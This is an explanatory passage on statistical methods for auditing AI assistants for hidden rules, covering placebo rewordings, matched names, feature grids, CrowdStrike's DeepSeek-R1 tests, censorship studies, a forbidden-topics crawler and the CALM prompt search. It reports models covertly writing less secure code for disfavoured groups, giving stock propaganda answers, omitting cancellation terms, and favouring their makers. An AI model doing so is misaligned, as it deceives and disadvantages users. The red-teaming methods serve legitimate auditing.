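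A placebo rewording has to be the same size as the suspect change, because larger rewordings cause more flips. Yang and colleagues measured what share of the tokens each suspect change altered, then had a model write a paraphrase that altered the same share, to within half a percentage point. A one-word change should be compared with one-word placebos, since full rewrites would cause so many flips that almost any rule would look like ordinary sensitivity to wording. Comparing a full rewrite with a one-word placebo would cause the opposite error and make ordinary sensitivity look like a rule.

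Placebos can also expose a wrong explanation for a real effect. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), researchers put lines of French–English vocabulary in front of English test questions for a small French model. Its scores rose by 2.33 percentage points with the vocabulary and by 2.60 points with unrelated placebo lines, so the vocabulary's content did not explain the gain.

Sometimes the suspect effect remains after comparison with a neutral edit. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the neutral word "standing" into the same inputs for five models. On average, "Black" raised the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.102 and "White" by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The effect of "Black" is therefore much too large to come from simply inserting a word.

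### Matching names

When an auditor suspects a rule about a particular name, the placebos should be other names that resemble it in everything except the suspected rule. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid control in medical research, and both apply here. The control must have no causal link to the effect under study, so a placebo name must not trigger the rule. It must also be open to the same distortions as the suspected name. A short, common name is a poor control for a long, rare one because a model may handle the two differently for reasons unrelated to any rule.

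Names differ in token count as well as in length. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) point out that a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may keep "Emily" as one token but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". They checked 497,583 first names from Florida voter records against the tokenizers of 12 models, and only 4,052 were a single token in all 12. Among the more common names, 64.8 percent of those associated with white men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1 percent of those associated with Black women. An auditor who matched such names only on how common they are could therefore confuse the effect of race with the effect of token count.

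A name's racial associations and the number of tokens it splits into can both affect a model's answers. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, put 686 first names into multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which wrong answers misled BERT, an early language model. Names with the same number of tokens but different racial associations led to different mistakes, and so did names with the same associations but different numbers of tokens. Newer models may be less sensitive, but matching placebo names to the suspect name on both takes little effort. Many open models have public tokenizers, so an auditor can choose placebos with the same token count as the suspect name in several of them, even if the audited assistant's own tokenizer is secret.

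Placebo names should also match the suspect name in tone and fame, since "Grace Hope" contains two words with pleasant meanings, and a model has far more information about a film star than about a dentist. If the suspect is a politician and the placebos are private citizens, an outlying result for the suspect may only show that the assistant is careful about politicians, whereas the same result against politicians of similar rank suggests something particular to the suspect.

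### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant has a rule about Ingrid Solvang, a town councillor. The auditor writes 50 different requests, such as for a speech introducing her or a summary of her career. As placebos, the auditor draws 39 other councillors at random from towns of similar size, with names of similar length, rarity and token count. The auditor will send each request once with each of the 40 names, for a total of 2,000 messages. Before sending any, the auditor decides to call Solvang an outlier if the assistant's refusal rate for her is at least 10 percentage points higher than for any placebo.

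The assistant refuses 13 of the 50 requests about Solvang. The first placebo on the list gets only 4 refusals. On 11 requests the assistant refuses only for Solvang, and on 2 it refuses only for the other councillor, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.02. An auditor who stopped there would report a hidden rule. The other placebos change the picture:

| Refusals out of 50 | Number of placebo councillors |
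|---|---|
| 1–4 | 11 |
| 5–8 | 15 |
| 9–12 | 8 |
| 13–16 | 5 |

Five placebos have at least as many refusals as Solvang. The p-value for an outlier has the same form as in the permutation test, with $n$ placebos in place of the random deals:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of placebos with at least as many refusals}}{n + 1}$$

This gives 6/40, or 0.15. If one of the five has exactly 13 refusals, the smallest gap is zero. The auditor has no good evidence of a rule about Solvang in particular.

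If the assistant had refused 27 requests about her, the p-value would be 1/40, or 0.025, and the gap to the highest placebo would be 22 points. The auditor should then repeat the test with new requests and new placebos before publishing.

The number of placebos limits how small the p-value can get. With 19 placebos the minimum is 0.05, and an auditor who tested 60 suspect names with a Bonferroni correction would need at least 1,199 for any name to pass at the 0.05 level. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg method still works when many suspects share one set of placebos, which saves messages.

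Extra messages are usually better used for more placebos than for more answers per name. In the table, refusal rates vary between councillors with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, whereas chance alone would produce about 5. The rest comes from real differences in how the assistant reacts to each name, which more answers will not remove. Sending 200 requests per name instead of 50 would take 8,000 messages and reduce the standard deviation only to about 7 points. With 50 requests per name, the same 8,000 messages could cover 159 placebos and lower the smallest possible p-value to 0.006.

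These p-values are also valid only on average over possible sets of placebos, as Bates and colleagues stress. With 39 placebos, a harmless name will beat all of them 2.5 percent of the time on average, but about one auditor in seven will draw a set that a harmless name beats more than 5 percent of the time.

### When no harmless substitute exists

Some inputs have no natural placebo. For example, an auditor testing whether a company's assistant goes easy on that company can't find a second scandal that is identical except for the company involved. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, solved this by using other models and other stories as controls. They asked 21 models from seven companies 25 kinds of question about 206 negative news stories involving those companies, and had other models score how favourable each reply was.

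A simple comparison would be unfair because one company's scandals may be milder than another's, and some models may give kinder answers about everything. Suppose company A's models score 0.60 on stories about A and 0.50 on stories about other companies, while the other companies' models score 0.55 and 0.50 on the same two groups. A's stories are then probably somewhat milder, and only the remaining difference of 0.05 (0.10 minus 0.05) counts as partiality. Finke and Casper's statistical model makes this adjustment while also allowing for differences between individual stories, questions and judges.

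Partiality was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, on a scale where 1 means complete favouritism. All four p-values were below 0.00001 in a permutation test with a Holm correction. Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no significant partiality. An effect of 0.036 is too small for anyone to notice in a few conversations, and without the controls the differences between stories would hide it.

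### Who decides which changes are harmless

In all these tests, the auditor picks the comparison set, and that choice can decide the result. In the Fisher example, "biostatistician" was in the harmless set and "geneticist" was not, although Fisher worked in genetics too. With "geneticist" in the set, the test would not have reported it. A company that wants to deny a rule can choose placebos that change the answers a lot, and an auditor who wants to find one can do the reverse.

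Fixing the set before collecting any answers prevents this kind of tuning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* is a good example. The researchers had a language model reword each of 285 prompts once, with instructions to keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the options. Two judge models checked each rewording, and the researchers discarded any that either judge objected to on any point, leaving 262 for the test. They did not repair rejected rewordings or use the tested models' answers to decide what to keep. Finke and Casper publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before running their main experiment. An auditor working with names can write down the matching rules and let a program draw the placebos at random.

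This does not guarantee a good set of placebos. In the Solvang example, the five councillors with 13 to 16 refusals might all have been involved in the same planning scandal as Solvang. If the assistant had a rule about the scandal, the placebos that made Solvang look normal would be further cases of that rule. The auditor should therefore look for what the highest placebos have in common and test any pattern on new names. Bots and colleagues make a similar point about medical studies, where nobody can verify that a control shares the distortions of the thing under study. They cite a review of 184 papers that used such controls, of which only 4.3 percent gave a reason for assuming that it did. Publishing the full list of placebos at least lets a critic replace the doubtful ones and run the test again.

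A set of placebos can also be too broad by accident. Yang and colleagues warn that automatic paraphrases sometimes change the meaning, which makes the placebos look more disruptive than they should and hides real effects. The same trade-off arises in medicine. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) used drugs known not to cause the illness in question to correct the p-values of drug-safety studies. They estimated that at least 54 percent of published findings with p-values below 0.05 were not significant after correction. According to Bots and colleagues, such corrections also make a study more likely to miss a real effect.

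Swapping matched names can also miss the influence of gender or background, because a model can infer these from other clues. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, altered models' internal representations of such attributes in four simulated decisions, including credit scoring and college admissions. They often found a substantial influence where swapping words in the input had shown little or none. An outsider can't alter a model's internal representations, but can vary other clues, such as a school or a hobby, as well as the name.

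An auditor can check whether the test is too lenient by running it on an effect that certainly exists. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked the model whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87 percent of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96 percent for the larger one, and the test detected the effect easily. For a subtler check, the auditor can set up an assistant through a company's API, instruct it to be slightly less helpful about one of the placebo names, and see whether the test flags that name as an outlier. If it doesn't, an ordinary result for the suspect name is only weak evidence that the assistant has no special rule for it.

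## Mapping rules that respond to meaning instead of exact words

A meaning-based rule has no trigger string to find, so the auditor looks for situations where the assistant behaves differently. For example, the phone company's assistant usually omits the free cancellation period when a customer seems likely to leave.

The auditor writes many different messages for each situation, then compares, say, the omission rate for 20 messages about moving abroad with the rate for 20 about something else.

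### Changing one dimension at a time

The auditor starts from a situation that seems to set off the rule, lists its features and changes one while keeping the others:

| Feature | Starting situation | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | End of a phone contract | End of a broadband contract |
| Company named | A rival network | An electricity supplier |
| Person asking | The customer | A journalist comparing contracts |
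| Purpose | Switching provider | Planning a household budget |

If the omission rate stays at 70 percent for the journalist and falls to 20 percent for the household budget, the omission depends on the purpose of the request, not on who is asking.

Changing who is asking can make an assistant more cautious about everything, so the auditor also needs control requests on another subject. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone, such as winning a promotion that would displace a superior. Their control requests shifted nobody's power, but models often refused them for other reasons. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal rose 2.13-fold for requests to take power from someone and 1.43-fold for the controls, so part of the increase was general wariness of AI agents.

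Some changes alter two features at once. Martorell and colleagues also swapped the nationalities of the user and the target, so that an American asked for help against a Chinese target in one version and a Chinese user asked for help against an American target in the other. When they estimated the effects of the user's and the target's nationality separately, they found that the models' bias against the United States came mostly from protecting American targets least. As a placebo, they swapped two neutral countries and found no bias beyond chance.

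When an auditor changes the person named in a question, the model may reply that it does not know the new person. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, sometimes counted such replies as refusals. An auditor can check whether the model knows each person by first asking a harmless question about them, such as where they were born. The study also found that refusal rates varied with the language of the prompt. The Russian assistants GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese.

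### Graded steps

To find where a rule begins, the auditor writes a series of messages that runs from clearly outside the suspected rule to clearly inside it. Every message to the phone company could end with "What happens when my contract ends?" and only the sentence before it would change:

| Opening sentence | Replies that omit the cancellation period (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| "I'm very happy with the service." | 20% |
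| "I'm doing my household budget." | 21% |
| "Prices seem to be going up everywhere." | 24% |
| "My brother pays half as much elsewhere." | 66% |
| "I've found a cheaper offer and want to switch." | 70% |

The jump between the third and fourth steps suggests that the rule begins to apply when the customer compares prices between companies. The auditor can then write new messages that fall between those two steps. People who have not seen the replies should order the steps, because an auditor who orders them after seeing the replies can make almost any set of rates look like a trend.

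Martorell and colleagues scaled requests by the size of the group that would lose power. The models refused 13.8 percent of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3 percent of requests to take it from a whole society. Control requests on the same scale showed no trend, so mentioning a society does not alone explain the rise.

An auditor can also run the same scale on several topics. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) used ten topics, from drugs to privacy, with requests at five levels of harm and two paraphrases of each request. If a model starts refusing at level two on one topic but at level four on the other nine, it may have a special rule about that one topic.

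### Grids for rules that need two conditions

To find a rule that needs two or more conditions together, the auditor can use a grid, which tests every combination of the features.

Martorell and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user gained power and nobody lost it, 14.5 percent of those in which someone lost power and the user gained none, and 23.6 percent of those in which the user took power from someone. The last rate is 6 percentage points higher than the other two combined.

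Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, built a grid that shows a much stronger one. They wrote requests about lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 topics and varied three features:

- the place, which was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country
- the activity, which was either expressing an opinion or organising other people
- the stance, which was for or against the government

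This makes 12 versions of each topic, or 216 requests, plus 12 non-political placebos. Only the city names and the word for the government changed between places.

Four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) refused none of the requests about the foreign democracy and 0.3 percent of those about the fictional country. For requests about China, Liu and colleagues' published averages imply roughly these refusal rates:

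| Requests about China | Expressing an opinion | Organising people |
|---|---|---|
| For the government | 1% | 23% |
| Against the government | 1% | 66% |

The interaction measures how much more one feature matters when the other is present. With $r_{11}$ for the refusal rate when a request has both features, $r_{10}$ and $r_{01}$ for the rates with one and $r_{00}$ for the rate with neither, it is

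$$I = (r_{11} - r_{10}) - (r_{01} - r_{00})$$

Opposing the government raises the refusal rate for organising from 23% to 66% but leaves the rate for opinions at 1%, a difference in effect of 43 points.

An auditor who already has a refused request should start from it and change one feature at a time. A request to organise against the Chinese government is refused 66 percent of the time. Changing the country to the foreign democracy lowers that rate to 0 percent, replacing the call to organise with an opinion lowers it to 1 percent, and making the stance supportive lowers it to 23 percent. If the auditor had started with a supportive opinion about the foreign democracy, changing any one of these features would have produced almost no refusals, and the auditor would have concluded that none of them mattered. Changing one feature at a time also takes far fewer tests than a full grid. Four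 features with five values each make 625 combinations, but only 16 of those differ from the refused one in a single feature.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known grid concerns DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with public weights in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether R1 wrote less secure programs for people and places that are politically sensitive in China. The researchers ran the raw model, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results.

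CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and they added a context such as "for a cybersecurity company", a place or group such as "based in Taiwan", both or neither. The published list fits a grid of 12 contexts by 9 places or groups, counting "none" as an option for each, plus 13 named organisations. None of these 121 settings has any bearing on how to write the program. The researchers sent each task five times in each setting, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

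Another language model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 randomly chosen programs by the same rules, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

R1's programs were vulnerable 19 percent of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but its figures give 43 percent. It also reports that mentions of the Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure, but it doesn't give rates or p-values for each setting.

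R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Western models almost always wrote the code. Before some refusals, R1 drafted a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, and then replied only that it couldn't help.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site had a working sign-up form, but anyone could open its admin panel without logging in. Over several attempts, 35 percent of the versions stored passwords insecurely. The researchers say that the flaws in a football fan club's website were less severe, but they published no rates for it.

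### How strong the evidence is

Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter carried by Lawfare, suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025), he pointed out that the 27 percent figure came from one very specific scenario. Because CrowdStrike left out the results for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Tibet in other contexts, he assumed they were less striking.

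The published figures allow a partial check, though these calculations are not CrowdStrike's. If each setting got 250 answers, five for each of the 50 tasks, the difference between 27.2 and 19 percent has a p-value of about 0.03, or 0.04 with Fisher's test. CrowdStrike had 120 settings to compare with the baseline, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0004, and the result for Tibet is far above that. Benjamini-Hochberg would count the result as significant only if at least 72 of the 120 settings had p-values of 0.03 or less.

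The worst of many settings will look bad even if none of them has any effect. If R1's true rate were 19 percent in all 120 settings, the worst one would still reach about 25 percent on average by chance. Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Identity or Prompt Noise?* with 30.73 million programs. They told seven models to write code as someone of a certain gender, country or occupation. In 12 of 14 comparisons, results varied most between countries, but shuffling the labels at random typically produced just as much variation. Country results varied most because there were fewer programs for each country, which made the averages noisier.

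The Tibet result could still be real, because the study was too small to settle it. By the usual formula, detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent with 80 percent power requires about 414 answers per setting in a single test, or about 1,000 with the correction for 120 comparisons. With 250 answers, a real effect of this size would pass the corrected threshold only about 9 percent of the time.

CrowdStrike's design allows a stronger test because every setting used the same 50 tasks. For each task, an analyst can subtract the number of vulnerable programs without the modifier from the number with it. A permutation test then repeatedly flips the signs of the 50 differences at random and counts how often their sum is at least as large as the real one. Comparing results within each task removes the variation between easy and hard tasks. If that variation made up half of the total variance, the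 p-value would fall from 0.03 to about 0.002. It would have to make up about 62 percent for the result to pass the corrected threshold. Analysts outside CrowdStrike would need the results for each task to run this test.

The grid also lets an analyst pool contexts. Tibet appeared with 12 contexts, for a total of 3,000 answers, and "no place or group" appeared with the same 12. Comparing those two sets could detect a rise as small as about 3 points. It would also answer Uren's question about Tibet outside industrial control systems.

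Pooling would separate the effect of mentioning Tibet from the effect of asking about a control system. The published comparison mixes the two. The Washington Post had reported on CrowdStrike's tests two months earlier, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes that report at length. The Post gives 22.8 percent as the rate of flawed answers for industrial control systems with no place or group named. The difference between that rate and the 27.2 percent for Tibet has a p-value of about 0.26. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures may come from a different run of the test, but nearly half of the published gap may be unrelated to Tibet.

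The grid also has no harmless foreign places, since its only places and groups are the United States, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, the South China Sea, Uyghurs, the Falun Gong and the Islamic State. Without matched controls such as Nepal or Portugal, nobody can tell whether R1 reacts to Tibet in particular or to any unusual addition to the prompt. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that removing a single phrase from a programming request can significantly change how often open models write insecure code. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), a scanner found between 34 and 71 security issues per persona in code by the open model GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 48 when the prompt described no persona. The study found no systematic pattern, although the highest count was 48 percent above the neutral one.

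The largest difference in code quality concerned the Islamic State. According to the Washington Post's figures, 42.1 percent of answers were unsafe when the Islamic State was running the control system. The difference is probably too large to be chance. But Western models also refuse to help the Islamic State because it is a terrorist group, so the result does not point to a rule about Chinese politics. An auditor could distinguish such a rule from a general reaction to notorious groups by comparing groups banned only in China, groups notorious everywhere, and obscure groups that nobody bans.

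The judge's errors are a smaller concern. If the judge was wrong equally often on secure and vulnerable code, the true gap is about 10 points instead of 8. But 85 checked programs spread over 121 settings can't show whether it made more mistakes on code that mentioned Tibet.

The refusals are much stronger evidence. A 45 percent refusal rate over 250 answers is about 112 refusals. Even if R1 had refused one request in ten without any modifier, the p-value would be far below one in a trillion, and correcting for 120 comparisons would make no difference. About 13 answers per version would be enough to detect a rise from 0 to 45 percent. The Washington Post also reported that R1 refused requests outright only for Falun Gong and for the Islamic State, which it turned down 61 percent of the time.

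CrowdStrike always used the phrase "run by the Falun Gong", so either a rule about the name or a rule about the movement could explain its results. To distinguish them, an auditor could describe the movement without naming it, or use the name in a task that does nothing for the movement, such as a program that counts how often the name appears in a library catalogue.

### Questions that R1 avoids and other models answer

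In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) mapped the subjects that R1 avoids. They first examined an existing set of 1,156 questions about topics sensitive in China and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83 percent of them. Many were dangerous requests that any cautious model would refuse, so R1's refusals were weak evidence of a special rule.

They therefore used other models as controls. They gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and discarded any that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B flagged as harmful. They then sent the rest to R1 and kept those it would not properly answer, which left about 10,030 questions.

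R1 openly refused only 2.7 percent of the prompts. For the other 97.3 percent, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer that praised China or repeated the government's position. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan has always been part of China. An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of these cases.

To compare topics fairly, Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 avoided all 30 questions on 66 topics. Its lowest avoidance rate was 67 percent, on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign. A topic where R1 avoided all 30 questions could have a true avoidance rate of about 90 percent, so the differences among the most avoided topics mean little. Because the 96 topics came from a list built around articles removed from the Chinese internet, the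 study shows how consistently R1 avoids sensitive subjects, but not where the avoidance stops. Finding that would require questions on progressively less sensitive subjects.

The avoidance rate also depended on the language. When Naseh and colleagues translated the 10,030 questions, R1 avoided 99.6 percent in Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi. The English rate is 100 percent because they had kept only questions that R1 avoided in English. If R1 had avoided many of these only by chance, the rate would have fallen in every language. The Chinese rate suggests that there were few such questions, so the drop in Farsi probably reflects a real difference.

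R1 showed no sign of avoidance when asked to summarise and translate 1,965 censored Chinese articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. The stock answers therefore seem to need a direct question as well as a sensitive subject. The refusals in CrowdStrike's test show that practical tasks are not always exempt, but there the Falun Gong was the customer, whereas in the translation test the sensitive movement or event was only the subject of a text. An auditor should treat the customer's identity and the subject of the text as separate features.

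R1's behaviour did not carry over evenly to related models. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is based on, avoided 13.4 percent of the same questions. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output avoided at most 0.3 percent. But CrowdStrike says that one of those six, with 70 billion parameters, often showed even stronger biases in its code than R1 did. If both findings are right, a model can treat people differently when writing code for them while answering questions about them normally. A clean result on one task is therefore weak evidence about the other.

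### Tests of newer models

Liu and colleagues ran their grid on four newer Chinese models (Doubao, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and a DeepSeek model). It provides the matched places that CrowdStrike's grid lacked:

| Refusal rate | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical framework for a lawful petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities. The similar rates for foreign and fictional countries rule out a general reaction to place names.

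The Chinese models refused requests to organise people politically more often than requests to criticise the government. Averaged over all three places, they refused 23.6 percent of requests to express support for the government and 53.7 percent of requests to organise people in support of it. They refused 41.7 percent of requests to express opposition and 65.7 percent of requests to organise people against the government. Organising a non-political activity raised refusals by only 8 percentage points, so the word "organise" does not account for the pattern.

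The models evaded the request without openly refusing in 23 percent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. For instance, they sent the user to official channels or hedged until the answer was of little use. The effect of organising was about as large in Chinese as in English, but the gap between China and other countries was much smaller. Counting evasions as refusals widened that gap, but it stayed smaller than in English.

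Comparing different models gave much weaker evidence than comparing responses from the same model. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are stricter than American ones specifically about politics, using 58 harmful political requests and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The difference was 18.4 points, but a randomisation test gave a p-value of 0.24, and removing GPT-4o and Gemini reduced the difference to −0.9. With only four models from each country, one or two unusually permissive models can create or remove the difference.

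Sensitivity to China also varies widely between current models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests based on benign claims and with requests based on 50 factual claims critical of China. For ten of the models, the compliance rate was less than 10 points lower for the claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests based on those claims (83 percent) than with requests based on benign ones (70 percent).

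The closest repeat of CrowdStrike's code experiment is Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The American consulting firm used the same form of system prompt, including harmless settings such as a restaurant and a football fan club, with Claude Opus 4.6 and four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. The main finding was that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130 percent higher when the prompt named a US federal agency as the customer than when it named no customer. The scores of DeepSeek and MiniMax rose by 20 percent or less, Kimi's stayed the same and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

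This effect differs from the one CrowdStrike reported and is partly in the opposite direction. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, R1 had written its most secure code for American customers. The samples are also small. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, but only 1,016 got a vulnerability score, mainly because of refusals. With five models and 27 settings, that averages fewer than eight scored programs for each combination of model and setting, spread over several tasks. Booz Allen published no p-values or confidence intervals.

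The firm also paired requests to build tools for US agencies working on China with similar requests about Russia. This is a good control because a model that refuses all military work should refuse both. According to the appendix, every Chinese model complied with the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". But the report's chart shows average refusal rates on the China-related tasks ranging from 8 percent for DeepSeek to 80 percent for MiniMax. Two of the 11 requests about China also had no Russian counterpart, and the report uses one of these, a request for an app for Chinese whistleblowers, as its example.

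Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services. The firm also used the results to call for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. These facts don't make the measurements wrong, but they are reasons to want the results for each setting. Qwen3-Coder's increase is large enough to justify repeating the test with a few hundred programs for the federal agency and as many for ordinary American companies. That would show whether the increase is specific to the government or occurs with any American customer.

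## Searching for special cases nobody has reported

Grids and placebo tests need a suspected topic or name to test, such as Tibet or Ingrid Solvang. To find a rule that nobody suspects, an auditor has to generate candidates, usually in a loop. The auditor sends many inputs, scores the replies and uses the inputs that got the oddest replies to choose the next batch. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes an early version, in which one model wrote test questions, a chatbot answered them and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Part of that search looked for groups of people whom the chatbot discussed more offensively than others.

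### Running a long list

In the simplest search, the auditor puts each entry of a long list into the same sentence and looks for replies that stand out, without using earlier replies to choose later entries. Keller did this with 250,000 words on the iPhone.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese censors have removed, and asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on each one through DeepSeek's API. Four requests produced an error message and eight came back blank. In another 72 cases, R1's reasoning used words from the topic but its final answer used none of them. None of these problems occurred with 20 harmless control topics.

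Those 20 controls are weak evidence. R1 failed on 84 of the 646 topics, or 13 percent, and at that rate 20 topics would produce no failures about 6 percent of the time. The control prompts also left out the words "in China", so the mention of China may explain part of the difference.

A bulk run can also reveal a special case by accident. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) sent 37,500 questions to many models to see whether they gave the same facts to different kinds of people. Only 95 requests ended in an error, a rate of 0.25 percent that looks like noise. The researchers blamed their script, but the errors continued after they rebuilt it to send requests in batches and retry up to five times. A pattern appeared only when they sorted the errors by topic. About 70 percent concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and those came from two models made by the French company Mistral.

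Auditors can use a model to turn a short list of topics into many questions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) started with 12 topics that are sensitive in China. GPT-5.2 listed 20 well-known aspects of each topic and wrote four questions about every aspect, for a total of 960.

Counting refusals can miss rules that change replies in other ways. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) instead picked out the scenarios on which different companies' models disagreed most. An auditor can similarly send the same inputs to several assistants and look for cases where one assistant's reply differs from the rest. This misses any rule that all the assistants share.

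A list also contains only what its author thought to include. A list of censored Chinese news stories, for example, would not have included Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whose name ChatGPT would not write.

### The forbidden-topics crawler

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, get the list from the model itself. Their program works like a web crawler, which follows links from one page to the next:

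1. The crawler asks the model about a starting term, at first just "a sensitive topic". It also writes the opening words of the model's reply, so that the model continues with a list of things it avoids. The crawler keeps the first ten items.
2. It translates any Chinese items into English and removes those that are too similar to terms it already has.
3. For each new term, the model writes six requests, and the crawler sends them back to the model. If the model refuses to write or answer at least half of them, the crawler records the term as refused.
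4. Refused terms become possible starting terms, and the crawler picks one at random for the next round.

At the end, a language model groups the refused terms into topics.

The six requests are needed because a model's list of forbidden topics is only generated text, like ChatGPT's explanations of the "David Mayer" error. An earlier version of the crawler asked a fixed question about each term, such as what the model thought of it. That worked for fraud and misinformation, but it missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as asking the model about its personal preferences.

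Rager and colleagues measured the crawler's recall, the share of known forbidden topics that it finds, on Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose published safety training data covers 36 topics. With a limit of 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of them, or 83 percent, according to the detailed results (the paper's abstract gives 31). Repeatedly asking the model what it refuses to discuss found 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler added very little on this model.

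The crawler did much better on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek had retrained. Direct questions revealed none of the subjects that are politically sensitive in China, while the crawler found refusals about Tibet, protests, human rights and the Covid pandemic. The original Llama 3.3 refused none of these, so the refusals probably came from DeepSeek's training. This is hard to reconcile with Naseh and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek's smaller models avoided at most 0.3 percent of sensitive questions. The two studies used different questions and may also have run the models in different formats.

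The storage format affected refusals in R1-1776, a version of the model that the search company Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed version on a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. The crawler found refusals on ten groups of sensitive topics in a compressed copy, which stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, while the uncompressed model refused none of the ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been serving the compressed copy to customers, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

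The crawler works only if an auditor can write the start of the model's reply. Claude's API allowed this at the time, but the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not. The crawler also detects only refusals, so it could miss most of the stock answers that Naseh and colleagues got from R1. Its threshold also causes it to miss weaker rules. If a model refuses 30 percent of requests about a topic, the crawler will overlook that topic about three times in four.

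### Training a model to find revealing prompts

*CALM: Curiosity-Driven Auditing for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write prompts that expose hidden behaviour in another model. GPT-2 writes a short prompt, the target model continues the text, and a simple rule scores the result. Reinforcement learning then makes GPT-2 more likely to write prompts like those that scored well.

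Zheng and colleagues tried two scoring rules. One gave a point if the target's output contained a name from a list of US senators. The other gave a point if the output contained an offensive word and the prompt did not.

Training on the score alone has two weaknesses. GPT-2 learns nothing until a prompt succeeds, and after that it tends to repeat itself. CALM therefore rewards novelty too. It trains GPT-2 to maximise

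$$J_A + \lambda_I J_I - \lambda_{KL} J_{KL}$$

where $J_A$ is the average score, $J_I$ is the novelty bonus and $J_{KL}$ is a penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2, which helps to keep the prompts readable. The two $\lambda$ values set how much the bonus and the penalty count.

CALM measures novelty by training a small network to predict the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The predictions become accurate for tokens that GPT-2 has used often, so a large error marks an unfamiliar token. CALM multiplies the errors of two such predictors, one trained over the whole run and the other reset after every batch.

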